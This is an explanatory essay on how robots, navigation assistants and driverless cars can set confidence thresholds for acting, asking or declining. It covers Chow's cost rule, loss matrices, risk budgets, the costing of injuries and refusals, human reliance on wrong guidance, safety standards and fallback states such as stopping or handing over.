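Declining can also be pointless when it costs somewhat less than an error. If exactly one of two cans is the right one, the robot's best guess has at least an even chance of being correct, so a question is worth asking only if an error costs more than twice as much as the question. Charoenphakdee and colleagues follow most earlier work in assuming that declining costs less than half as much as an error. With five books to choose from, the best guess may have only a 20% chance, so a question can be worth asking once an error costs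 more than 1.25 times as much. In general, the agent never needs to decline if its threshold is at or below one divided by the number of options. This rule doesn't hold if the right book might be in another room, because the best guess may then have less than a 20% chance.

At the other extreme, declining may cost no more than a correct action, as with the order to give hot coffee to a toddler. The threshold is then 1 or higher, and no amount of confidence justifies acting. Asking and refusing usually have different costs, so a fuller rule treats them as separate options.

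### When some errors do more harm than others

The formula above gives every wrong answer the same cost. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for different costs, noting that a machine that reads a four as an asterisk may do less damage than one that reads it as a nine. An asterisk in the middle of a sum of money is easier to spot than an incorrect nine.

The solution is a loss matrix, a table of losses with a row for each action the agent could take, including declining, and a column for each possible state of the world. The agent multiplies each loss by the probability of its column, adds up each row, and picks the action with the lowest total. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) cites Chow's 1970 paper for the cost-based rule and works from the 2000s for the version in which some errors are worse than others, but Chow's 1957 paper contains both.

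Suppose an elderly person asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the probability that it is dry is 0.95. Saying "dry" when the floor is wet has a loss of 100, because the person may fall. Saying "wet" when it is dry has a loss of 1, because the person takes a little unnecessary care. Declining to answer has a loss of 2.

| What the robot does | Cost if the floor is dry (0.95) | Cost if the floor is wet (0.05) | Expected cost |
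|---|---|---|---|
| Says "dry" | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Says "wet" | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Declines | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best answer is "wet", although it is probably false. A robot that considered only its most likely answer would decline, because that answer's probability of 0.95 is below the threshold of 0.98. Declining costs more than twice as much as answering "wet".

With these costs, the robot should never decline, because declining always costs 2 and saying "wet" costs at most 1 on average. "Dry" has a lower expected cost than "wet" when its probability exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. In the general form given by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, the cut-off for choosing one of two answers is the cost of giving that answer wrongly, divided by the sum of the two error costs.

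If declining cost only 0.5, the robot would need two thresholds. It would say "wet" when the probability of a dry floor was below 0.5, decline between 0.5 and 0.995, and say "dry" above that. The option to decline is useful here only if declining costs less than about 0.99, which is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. When both errors cost the same, this limit is half the cost of an error, as with the two watering cans.

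One weakness of the example is that its matrix assumes the person believes the robot. A robot that answers "wet" whenever it is less than 99% sure the floor is dry will often be wrong, and people will learn to ignore it. Suppose they ignore a share f of its warnings, and that ignoring a warning on a wet floor costs the full 100. The expected cost of saying "wet" is then 0.95 + 5f. Once people ignore more than about a fifth of the warnings, declining to answer is better, provided they still take "I don't know" seriously. The robot could also say "I haven't checked, so treat it as wet", which is true and just as cautious.

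*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) derives the equivalent rule for answers that are numbers, such as the distance to a kerb or the amount of coffee in a cup. If the cost of an error equals its square, the agent should answer with the expected value, and decline when the variance around that value exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose declining is as bad as misjudging a distance by 5 cm, a cost of 25 cm². The agent should then answer if its typical error is 3 cm (a variance of 9 cm²) and decline if it is 6 cm (36 cm²).

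Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which is wrong for the clearance under a bridge. An estimate 10 cm too low sends the lorry on a detour, but one 10 cm too high may send it into the bridge. A router should use a figure well below its average estimate, for the same reason that the robot reports "wet".

In the rule from Cheng and colleagues, the cost of declining can also vary from case to case, so a robot can have a lower threshold when its owner is asleep and a question would wake them. That lower threshold makes sense only for errors that can wait until morning to be fixed.

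### From one step to a whole task

A robot that tidies a room makes many decisions in a row. If a task has twenty steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success, and failures are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. At least one step therefore fails in nearly one task in five.

To finish 99% of twenty-step tasks without an error, a robot needs a success rate of about 0.9995 at every step. A designer should therefore set the acceptable risk for the whole task and divide it among the steps, so that a 1% risk over twenty steps allows 0.05% per step.

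Errors at different steps are often correlated. A robot that has misunderstood which room to tidy, for example, will get many steps wrong. In a 20-step task with a 1% error rate at each step, the chance of completing every step correctly could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. The error budget still holds, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

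A threshold of 0.99 is the minimum confidence for carrying out a step, so steps can have higher confidence than that. If the steps the robot carries out succeed 99.9% of the time on average, a twenty-step task succeeds about 98% of the time. The 82% figure applies when every step only just meets the threshold.

A longer task does not always need a higher threshold. If each error adds a fixed cost, like putting one towel on the wrong shelf, the total expected cost is the sum over the steps, and Chow's rule already gives the best decision at each step. The length of the task matters when one error ruins the rest, or when somebody has promised that the whole job will be done properly. The cost of an error, Cw, may also rise as the task progresses, because a robot that drops a tray at step nineteen wastes the eighteen steps before it.

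Giving each step an equal share of the risk budget is simple, but it causes more declines than necessary. At a threshold of 0.99, preventing one more error takes about 100 extra declines, and at 0.999 it takes about 1,000. If two steps use these different thresholds, moving the thresholds closer together can reduce declines without adding errors. When errors are equally harmful at every step and questions are equally disruptive, a single threshold for all steps is best. Difficult steps then use more of the risk budget than easy ones.

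Declines also accumulate. A robot that acts on 85% of its decisions will interrupt a twenty-step task three times on average, and will finish without a question only about 4% of the time. Near a threshold of 0.9995, preventing one more error takes about 2,000 more declines. Checking the result of each step may be better. If a check catches nine errors out of ten while the robot can still correct them, a 1% failure rate falls to 0.1% without any questions.

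### What to do when the costs are unknown

Many designers will not have a figure for Cw. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, gives three reasons: costs are hard to estimate, differ between types of error, and can change after the system has been trained. Franc and colleagues add that the costs of an error and a rejection may be in different physical units. For a household robot, errors might be measured in injuries and rejections in minutes.

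A designer can instead limit how often the agent declines, or how often it is wrong when it acts. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the agent acts on requests whose expected cost of error is below a cut-off and declines those above it. The approaches differ only in how the designer chooses the cut-off. Chow had proved this in 1957 for a fixed rejection rate and errors of equal weight.

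The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 orders, sorted from the safest to the most doubtful.

| Chance that the robot is wrong | Orders | Expected wrong actions | Coverage if it acts on this row and those above | Share of its actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 92% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 97% | 2.1% |
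| 50% | 30 | 15 | 100% | 3.5% |

If the owner will put up with 80 questions per 1,000 orders, the robot should ask about the orders in the bottom two rows and act on the other 920, with about ten wrong actions. By setting this limit, the owner also judges how bad an error is, perhaps without realising it. Acting at a 5% risk makes sense only if an error is no worse than 20 questions, and asking at a 20% risk makes sense only if an error is at least as bad as five. If an error could break somebody's wrist, it is far worse than 20 questions, and the owner should allow the robot to ask more.

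Now suppose the owner allows at most 1% of the robot's actions to be wrong. The robot can act on the top two rows and on 100 of the 120 orders in the third, which gives nine errors in 900 actions. Mathematically, it should pick the 100 at random, though a real robot could ask about all 120 instead. Franc and colleagues show that randomising is usually unnecessary when risks vary smoothly instead of coming in blocks.

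The 1% limit allows individual actions with a 5% chance of error, because the safe orders bring down the average. If the robot receives another 1,000 very easy orders, each with a 0.2% risk of error, it can also act on 37 of the orders that have a 20% chance of going wrong, even though those orders are no safer than before. Folding enough towels could therefore allow a robot to move a hot pan despite a high risk of error. A limit on the average makes sense only for a group of actions whose errors do similar harm.

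A fixed abstention rate suits an operator with a fixed number of staff to answer questions, but it doesn't adjust to conditions. On a day when snow has closed the main roads, many more routes are doubtful, yet the agent still has to act on 92% of requests. A limit on errors would make the agent decline more often that day, provided its confidence score falls when conditions get worse.

A classifier with an overall limit on abstention may also abstain more often on some kinds of case than on others. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested this on four standard datasets in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*. In one of them, a dataset about abalone, only 335 of 4,177 examples belonged to the rare class. An existing method with an overall limit of 10%, and equal costs for both errors, abstained on 30% of the rare cases and 8% of the common ones. Its sensitivity,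 the share of rare cases it recognised, was 46%. A new method with a separate 10% limit for each class abstained on about 9% of the rare cases and 10% of the common ones, and its sensitivity was 78%. That difference would matter a great deal for a robot if wet floors were the rare class.

However, the older method did just as well at this limit once the researchers specified that a missed rare case counted twice as heavily as a false alarm. It declined on 11% of the rare cases and 10% of the common ones, with a sensitivity of 78%. At a 30% limit, the new method was ahead again, with a sensitivity of 83% against 73%. Still, a rough guess at the relative costs gave much of the benefit of separate limits, which is encouraging for designers who know which error is worse but not by how much.

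Guan suggests postponing the choice until a search program has found pairs of thresholds that make one kind of error as rare as possible without making the other more common, subject to a limit on abstentions in each class. The owner then picks one of these pairs, and can pick again if the costs change. Cheng and colleagues dispute that costs are harder to specify than rejection rates, and argue that people can state the cost of a rejection more easily. Both views seem partly right for robots. The cost of asking a question is easy to estimate because anyone can time it, but the cost of a wrong action is harder to estimate because it may include an injury that has never happened.

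### A rare death against many small savings

In an expected-cost calculation, enough small savings can offset one large loss. Suppose a designer counts a death as equal to 100 million needless questions. If an action has a one in 200 million chance of killing someone, its expected cost is 0.5 needless questions. Asking would cost 1, so the robot acts. Over two billion such actions, the robots would kill about ten people and spare their users two billion short questions.

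Many people would object that sparing users any number of questions cannot make up for ten deaths. Each user gains a few seconds, and nobody would be wronged by having to answer one more question, whereas ten people lose their lives, and they may be bystanders who never used the robot.

People often accept tiny risks of death for convenience, for example when they drive to a shop they could have walked to. A rule that allowed no risk of death would stop a robot from moving near anyone. Declining to act can also kill, as when a car stops in a lane of moving traffic.

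Giving a death more weight makes the robot more cautious, but it still allows some risk of killing someone to avoid an inconvenience. If a death counts as much as 100 million questions, and declining to answer counts as much as 1,000, perhaps because the passenger would miss a flight, then a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone is justified. Giving a death ten times more weight would lower the justified chance to one in a million, and a greater inconvenience would raise it again.

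A hard cap can block this trade. The agent first discards every option whose chance of causing death or serious injury exceeds a fixed limit, then picks the option with the lowest expected cost from the rest. The same limit applies to declining. If every option exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one least likely to cause serious harm. With a cap of one in a billion, the robot would not take the one in 200 million risk, regardless of the missed flight. The cap has to apply to each action, because a limit on the average would let safe actions offset dangerous ones.

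Even with the cap, two billion actions, each with a risk of death just under the limit of one in a billion, would kill about two people, so whoever sets the limit has to consider the size of the fleet. The cap is still worth adding, partly because the inputs to the expected cost are so uncertain. If a designer sets the price of a death ten times too low, Chow's rule allows ten times too much risk, and a cap limits the damage from that mistake.

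A robot can't use a confidence score to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, because no one has enough cases to check the score. In practice, a designer would have to enforce the cap with rules based on conditions the system can observe, such as an unresolved report that a bridge is out.

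## Estimating what a wrong action costs

Chow's rule derives a threshold from the cost of a wrong action. The designer has to supply that cost, and the threshold depends heavily on it. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) looked for the best threshold for a model that recognises human activities. The best policy accepted every prediction when an error cost half as much as deferring to a fallback, but deferred often when an error cost 20 times as much as deferring. They leave both costs for the practitioner to specify.

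A designer can estimate the expected harm of a wrong action from the probability that someone or something carries out the wrong answer, the probability that a person catches the error in time, and the harm if nobody does. A robot carries out its own answers, so the first probability is close to one, and a person can prevent the harm only by noticing the error and stopping the robot. An owner who sees a robot lift the wrong watering can has several seconds to object, but perhaps only one second if it tips a kettle over the wrong cup. With a navigation assistant, both probabilities depend on the user.

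### A desert shortcut, costed in hours

Suppose an assistant can send a driver down a desert track that saves half an hour compared with the highway. If the track is impassable and the driver gets stuck, the tow, the damage and the lost time together are as bad as losing 200 hours. That figure is invented but plausible. The $5,000 of damage in Pujol's headline about the Interstate 15 detour equals 200 hours at $25 an hour, and Lin and colleagues mention a family who were stranded on a dirt road in the Australian outback for four days, or 96 hours for each of them.

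The highway takes half an hour longer than the track when the track is clear. The threshold is therefore (200 − 0.5) / 200, or 0.9975, and the assistant should suggest the track only if the chance that it is impassable is below one in 400.

This assumes that every driver presses on until the car is stuck. If 80% of them see the trouble coming and turn back, at a cost of one hour, the expected cost of a wrong suggestion is

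0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 200 = 40.8 hours

The threshold falls to 1 − 0.5/40.8, or about 0.988, so the assistant can act when its risk of being wrong is no more than about one in 82. In the table below, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of a wrong suggestion (hours) | Highest acceptable chance that the track is impassable | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.2% | 0.988 |
| Turning back costs 2 hours instead of 1 | 41.6 | 1.2% | 0.988 |
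| The track saves 1 hour instead of half an hour | 40.8 | 2.5% | 0.975 |
| Getting stuck costs 400 hours instead of 200 | 80.8 | 0.6% | 0.994 |
| Getting stuck costs 2,000 hours | 400.8 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 50% of drivers turn back instead of 80% | 100.5 | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 95% turn back | 10.95 | 4.6% | 0.954 |
| 99% turn back | 2.99 | 17% | 0.833 |

What a driver loses by turning back hardly affects the acceptable risk. Doubling any one of the time saved, the harm, or the share of drivers who press on changes that risk by about a factor of two, so the most important one to estimate is whichever the designer knows least well. A router can estimate the time saved to within a few minutes. But the share of drivers who press on could be anywhere from 1% to nearly all, and the harm could be anything from a lost afternoon to a death, so a designer should spend most of the effort on estimating those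 two.

Many drivers ignore their devices, but this lowers the threshold only if they reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. If half of all drivers ignore every suggestion and stay on the highway, half of the strandings are prevented but half of the time saved is lost, so the threshold doesn't change. If drivers follow right suggestions with probability r and wrong ones with probability w, the odds of being right that the assistant needs before making a suggestion are w/r times what they would be if everyone complied. A designer therefore needs to know both rates to set the threshold.

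### How often people follow wrong guidance

The evidence on drivers is thin. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* covers a survey of 1,601 UK drivers by the RAC, a British motoring organisation. Of those who used a sat-nav, 89% said they sometimes ignored its directions, and only 12% said they followed them without question. But they mostly ignored directions to find a quicker route, and a driver who knows a way round the traffic may still fail to notice that an instruction is dangerous. In the same survey, 19% said they had nearly got stuck after following their sat-nav down a dead end.

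*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator experiments on how drivers decide, each with 54 drivers, in which an automated car suggested a route, an overtaking manoeuvre or a swerve to avoid a collision. When drivers had more than about 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available, given the system's accuracy and how they rated the stakes. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices whatever the car suggested, such as always avoiding a collision. People can evidently allow for a system's average accuracy if they have a few seconds to think. But a driver who knows that 5% of suggestions are wrong still doesn't know which ones, and so may discount right and wrong suggestions equally, in which case the threshold stays the same.

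Military cadets were better at rejecting wrong advice than the general public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying aircraft with an AI system's help. Wrong advice misled 143 of 1,592 members of the public (9.0%) and 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The 9.0% is a share of the whole public sample, which probably includes people who received correct advice, so the public likely followed a larger share of the wrong advice it received. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets were no better than the public at using correct advice. These results do not transfer directly to phone navigation in a car, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that over-reliance on automated systems varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

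The most usable numbers come from *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), in which 12 blind and low-vision participants used an app at home to identify groceries from photographs. Each participant made 30 attempts on a set of 15 products, judging each time whether the app was right. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants accepted about 96% of its correct labels and, on average, 51% of its wrong ones, so w/r was about 0.53. If drivers judged the desert track equally well before setting off, and none turned back later, the assistant would need odds of about 210 to one instead of 399 to one, which would lower the threshold only from 0.9975 to about 0.995.

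Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the trials where they accepted a wrong label, and they did no better on a second round with the same products. The app already answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low, so these errors had passed its confidence threshold.

Whether people caught an error depended on what else they could perceive. People can tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth by how they feel in the hand, but not Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. A blind walker can use a cane to find a bench on a path that the assistant described as clear, but not to tell that they are on the wrong street. Designers should therefore estimate the chance of catching each kind of error separately.

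Errors that users cannot check do little to lower their trust. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used a photo-description app running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app answered 22.2% of requests incorrectly and declined 10.8%, but participants chose one of the two lowest of five trust ratings in only 26 of 446 complete diary entries, typically after they had acted on an answer at once or asked a sighted person. Many of the mistakes, such as a wrong medication dosage, were hard to notice. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but users who encounter fewer may also check less often.

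Blind users seem to be more careful with directions. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight people used ChatGPT's live video mode to find stairs, an umbrella and a sheltered bench. Its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear, and it told one participant about a staircase behind her that did not exist. Participants relied on their hearing, hands and canes instead, and one said of the directions, "I was not following it". However, two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary, so we can't tell from the study how much harm the directions would do to someone walking alone. In *Say It My Way*, blind participants also trusted an assistant less for locating things than for other tasks, and some checked its answers by cane or touch.

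*NaviNote* (2026), a study of a navigation assistant for blind and low-vision people, found only one case in 605 in which a participant accepted invented information. That figure combines how often the assistant invented something with how often people believed it, so it doesn't measure how likely a user is to follow a wrong answer. Users also need a reason to check. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would double-check anything to do with medicine, but a walker who doesn't know that a footbridge is out has no similar reason to check.

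None of these studies measured how often a blind pedestrian walking alone acts on a wrong direction. Until someone does, a cautious designer could assume that users catch about half of the errors that touch or hearing might reveal and almost none of the rest.

### What hazard grades can supply

Car engineers already estimate similar quantities under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. They grade a hazard, such as a car braking by itself on a motorway, on three scales.

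| Scale | What engineers grade | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst injury that is reasonably likely, to anyone inside or outside the car | S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous | E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than about 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others involved could avoid the harm | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% could avoid it) |

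On the last scale, the middle grades are C1, which means that at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, and C2, which means that at least 90% could. The three grades together give a level from A to D. Only a hazard with the top grade on every scale reaches D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until the hazard needs only ordinary quality control. The level determines how strictly engineers must develop and test the system, but not how confident the system should be in a particular decision.

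Controllability is the most useful grade for setting a threshold because it corresponds to the chance of catching an error. If 99% of drivers turn back from the desert track, the assistant can accept a 17% chance that it is impassable. If 90% turn back, it can accept only 2.4%. Moving from C1 to C2 can therefore cut the acceptable risk to a seventh. C3 is even less precise. It covers everything from just under 90% of drivers turning back to none, so the acceptable risk ranges from 2.4% down to 0.25%. A designer who has only the grade should use the cautious end of its range.

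Severity grades rank injuries, but the standard doesn't specify how much worse S3 is than S1. The scales also omit the time that a shortcut saves, so a designer can't calculate a threshold from the grades alone.

Exposure can be misleading here. A desert detour that drivers rarely need has low exposure, which lowers the level. But when the highway has closed and the assistant is deciding whether to suggest the track, the rare situation has already arisen. Discounting the harm for rarity would make the assistant take its biggest risks when drivers need the detour. Exposure is still useful for deciding which hazards to study first and for estimating how many people a whole fleet might injure. Detours also aren't always rare. Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* (2026) describes IAM RoadSmart data in which 42% of drivers said their sat-nav had rerouted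 them onto country lanes mid-journey.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but an AI model can give a wrong answer while working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from that kind of error. Neither standard covers directions from a phone on the dashboard, because the phone isn't part of the vehicle.

For service robots, the closest equivalent is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It requires makers to assess risks using the method in ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. Makers judge the severity of each possible harm and its probability, taking into account how often people are near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. ISO 13482 includes wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards, so a maker that follows it should already have considered what happens if the robot hands someone the wrong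 cup.

A risk assessment lists possible wrong actions, the people likely to be hurt, and some evidence on whether they could get out of the way. A healthy adult might step back from a moving robot arm when a toddler or a frail person could not. But the assessment ends with a judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the designer still has to put a number on how bad an injury would be.

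### Putting a price on injury

Governments already assign monetary values to injuries and delays when they decide which roads to improve. The US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $13.2 million in 2023. The figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

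At $25 an hour, a death valued at $13.2 million is equivalent to 528,000 hours. If one in 1,000 stranded drivers dies, the risk of death adds 528 hours to the expected cost of getting stuck. That is more than the 200 hours for the tow, repairs and delay combined, even though a designer might have left the risk out as negligible. If 80% of drivers turn back, including the risk of death raises the expected cost of a wrong suggestion from 40.8 hours to 146.4, and the threshold from 0.988 to 0.997.

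One objection to this method is that what people will pay for safety depends on their income, so a designer who used local incomes would build more dangerous robots for poorer households. The US department avoids this by using one figure for everyone. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that these prices come from people accepting small risks to themselves in return for some benefit, and that doesn't show that a company may impose the same risk on someone else at the same price.

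Surveys are another source of values, but their scales may be too short. Zhang and colleagues asked 315 drivers to rate the outcomes of driving decisions on a 21-point scale whose ends stood for extremes such as causing or saving a life. With zero in the middle, the scale has ten steps in each direction, so a death can count for at most ten times the smallest loss. The ratings may rank outcomes correctly, but a designer shouldn't use them as the costs in Chow's formula.

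Every abstention threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrong action is, even if the maker never states it. An assistant that suggests the track at a confidence of 0.95 accepts a 5% risk to save half an hour, so its maker is treating a wrong suggestion as being as bad as losing ten hours. If 80% of misdirected drivers turn back after losing an hour and the rest get stuck, the threshold implies that getting stuck is as bad as losing 46 hours, including any risk of death. Stating that number lets other people object to it. Anyone who thinks that no amount of saved time can justify certain risks should also set a hard cap on those risks.

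### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

A driver going the wrong way on the A5 near Milton Keynes, England, hit another vehicle head-on, and both drivers died. TaxiPoint reported that incorrect sat-nav directions appeared to have played a part, and that Google and Apple agreed in November 2024 to change their spoken prompts. An estimate that counted only harm to the sat-nav user would leave out the other driver's death.

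Bystanders should count at least as much as users, and arguably more, because the user gets something in return for the risk. The risks and benefits seem to even out in ordinary traffic, where most people are users on some days and bystanders on others, but not where the same people always bear the harm. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), describes how navigation systems divert holiday traffic at San Bernardino into the surrounding villages every Easter, until the residents can't get through.

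In that case the directions may be correct, because the village road may be quicker for each driver. Requiring more confidence that it is the quickest road would not help. The harm should instead be counted in the cost of a correct action, which was zero in the desert example. If each diverted car saves its driver half an hour but the residents lose half an hour between them, a correct suggestion is no better than declining. The threshold is then 1, as in the example of hot coffee for a toddler, so the assistant should never suggest the diversion.

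The SNSF-funded researchers favour giving drivers more responsibility. In Herisau, cars and delivery vehicles keep getting stranded on a steep gravel track that is closed to them. Giving drivers more responsibility could help there, because they could have read the signs. It would help the villagers less, because each driver who takes the quicker road has made a sensible choice, and only the company can see how many others it is sending the same way.

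### A maker who pays for refusals but not for accidents

The costs in these calculations fall on different people. If an assistant declines uncertain routes and keeps sending drivers the long way round, they may switch to a rival, and its maker loses money. When a driver gets stuck, the driver bears most of the loss, usually having accepted terms like Google's that put the risk on the user.

Suppose the maker of the desert assistant bears the full half-hour loss from each refusal but only 10% of the 40.8-hour loss from a wrong suggestion. The maker's best threshold is then 1 − 0.5/4.08, or about 0.88, so it would accept a 12% chance that the track is impassable, ten times the risk that is best overall. If it bears less than about 1.2% of the loss from a wrong suggestion, its best policy is always to suggest the track. A team that tunes the threshold to customer retention will also set it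 too low, even if everyone on the team cares about users' safety.

Bad publicity and lawsuits push in the other direction, but only when someone traces the harm to the device. Blind users of image-description tools often blame their own photograph when a low-stakes answer is wrong, according to research reviewed in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026). Some visually impaired people said they would put a navigation aid away after an error without deciding whether the aid was at fault. In either case, the maker may never hear about the error. The same review cites an experiment in which crowdworkers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to reduce over-reliance, so a maker may lose customers by helping users catch errors.

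A warning can shift responsibility to users without protecting them. Chang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's video mode displayed a message telling people not to use it for live navigation or for decisions affecting their safety. The message disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it, so a blind user might never learn of it.

The maker has most of the data needed to set a threshold, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide how much weight each outcome gets. Drivers know whether they have a spare tyre, water and a free afternoon, and could reasonably accept a lower threshold for delays that affect only themselves. They have no right to accept risks for oncoming traffic, so a regulator should set the minimum weight for harm to others. The regulator should include the harm from declining in the same calculation, because a maker that paid for every accident and nothing for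 refusals would keep drivers on the highway even when the track was almost certainly clear.

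## Estimating what declining costs and choosing a fallback

The cost of declining in Chow's formula is the cost of whatever happens next, so it depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. Unlike a chatbot, a car that declines at 60 mph is still moving, and its software has to choose an action within the next second. A robot may decline when it is halfway across a kitchen with a hot pan.

Suppose a wrong action costs 100 and a correct one costs nothing. If the car can stop on a clear shoulder at a cost of 1, the confidence threshold for driving on is (100 − 1) / 100, or 0.99. If it can only stop in a live lane, at a cost of 40, the threshold falls to 0.60. A car that is 80% sure driving on is correct should stop if there is a shoulder, but drive on if it can only stop in the live lane, because driving on costs 20 on average and stopping there costs 40.

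Driving on with a one in five chance of being wrong is still a poor result. Having a shoulder to stop on would have reduced the expected loss from 20 to 1, while raising the car's confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 would have reduced it only to 5. Designers may sometimes gain more from improving the fallback than from improving the model.

The threshold also changes during a trip. A car with 90% confidence that it can get through a tunnel with no shoulder should pull over before entering, but once inside it should keep going at the same confidence. It should therefore resolve any uncertainty before it enters. Even with 100% confidence in its route, it should allow for trouble in the tunnel. With a 5% chance of having to stop inside, entering has an expected loss of at least 2, which is already more than the loss from stopping outside.

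The costs of 1 and 40 are invented, but a designer can estimate real ones in the same way as the cost of a wrong action. Suppose a car blocks a lane for five minutes, and one such stop in 100,000 leads to a fatal crash. If a death counts as 528,000 hours, as in the desert example, the crash risk counts as 5.3 lost hours. Delaying 60 other drivers by two minutes each adds two hours, and the passenger loses five minutes, for a total of about 7.4 hours. On a clear shoulder, with a hundredth of the crash risk and no other drivers delayed, the total is about eight minutes, so the cost of stopping in the lane is more than 50 times as high.

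### The minimal risk condition

Engineers who build automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. It is a stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the vehicle might stop in its own lane or move out of traffic first.

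Despite its name, the condition doesn't have to be the least risky one available. A stop on the shoulder and a stop in a live lane can both qualify, although they lead to very different thresholds. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash. A car stopped at a junction and blocking an ambulance could meet it, so a designer has to add the harm from blocking the road separately.

Stopping doesn't always work as a fallback for other agents. A two-legged robot that cuts its motors will fall over, so it needs power to stay stable. A navigation assistant can't stop the vehicle, and the driver keeps moving whether or not it speaks.

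### From slowing down to handing over

Slowing down is usually the first thing to try because it leaves the other options open. At half the speed, a car needs about a quarter of the braking distance, and its sensors have more time to examine whatever is unclear. Waymo's driverless taxis now slow down when they detect that they may be in a freeway construction zone, according to the recall report the company filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Slowing is safe only if the traffic behind has time to react, and it helps only if a longer look is likely to resolve the doubt. A car that creeps along a freeway for miles becomes a hazard, so the software needs to limit how long it drives slowly.

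To hold still safely, a robot needs a safe place to stand, a stable posture and a rule for when to move again. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan still has to put the pan down safely. If the rule for moving again is wrong, a correct stop can turn into a wrong action. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

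An agent that retreats returns to a state known to have been safe. It needs a clear path back, sensors that cover that path, and some assurance that the earlier state is still safe. A robot that picked up a cup a few seconds ago can put it back on the shelf. A car can't reverse along a freeway, so its closest option is to pull over, which means crossing whatever is between it and the shoulder.

Taking a known route is often better than stopping, because the job still gets done. Iqbal and Kumar (2026) measured the gain in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, using simulated four-legged and humanoid robots that had weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each robot could take a direct route over hazards, a mixed route or an easy detour, or it could decline. One planner had learned only which route was best, so when Iqbal and Kumar tightened the limit on risk, it could only accept that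 route or decline. Other planners estimated how the robot would fare on each route and could switch to a safer one.

All the planners had the same limit of 5% of missions, on average, in which they could pick a route the robot couldn't reliably complete. The planners that could switch declined 7–8% of missions with the four-legged robots, compared with about 32% for the simpler planner. With the humanoids, they declined 35–36%, compared with 57%. Penalising the simpler planner in training for picking bad routes closed much of this gap, though the best penalty changed with the limit. Iqbal and Kumar assigned no loss to a declined mission. If a stranded robot causes a loss, the ability to switch is worth more than their figures for risk alone suggest.

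A known route is a safe fallback only if the agent is confident enough in that route too and the route has room for everyone the system sends there.

Handing over to a person requires someone who is free, a working connection, enough information to judge the situation, and time. A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second, so it usually has to slow down or stop before anyone can help, and it needs somewhere safe to wait. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that an unsure Waymo car contacts remote staff for advice, they indicate the safest action, and the car normally carries it out. The staff don't drive the car. Handing over therefore can't replace holding still. Another drawback is that each request interrupts somebody.

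The incidents below went wrong in different ways.

| Event | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| A Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it, October 2023 | Wrong action, taken as a fallback |
| Waymo cars stalled in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Costly declines, many of them probably needless |
| Waymo cars entered freeway construction closures, April to November 2026 | Wrong actions |
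| California barred Waymo from freeways and the company paused freeway trips nationwide, November 2026 | Withdrawal of a whole class of trips |
| Google Maps showed the open A9 as closed, September 2026 | Needless decline, with a poor route as the fallback |

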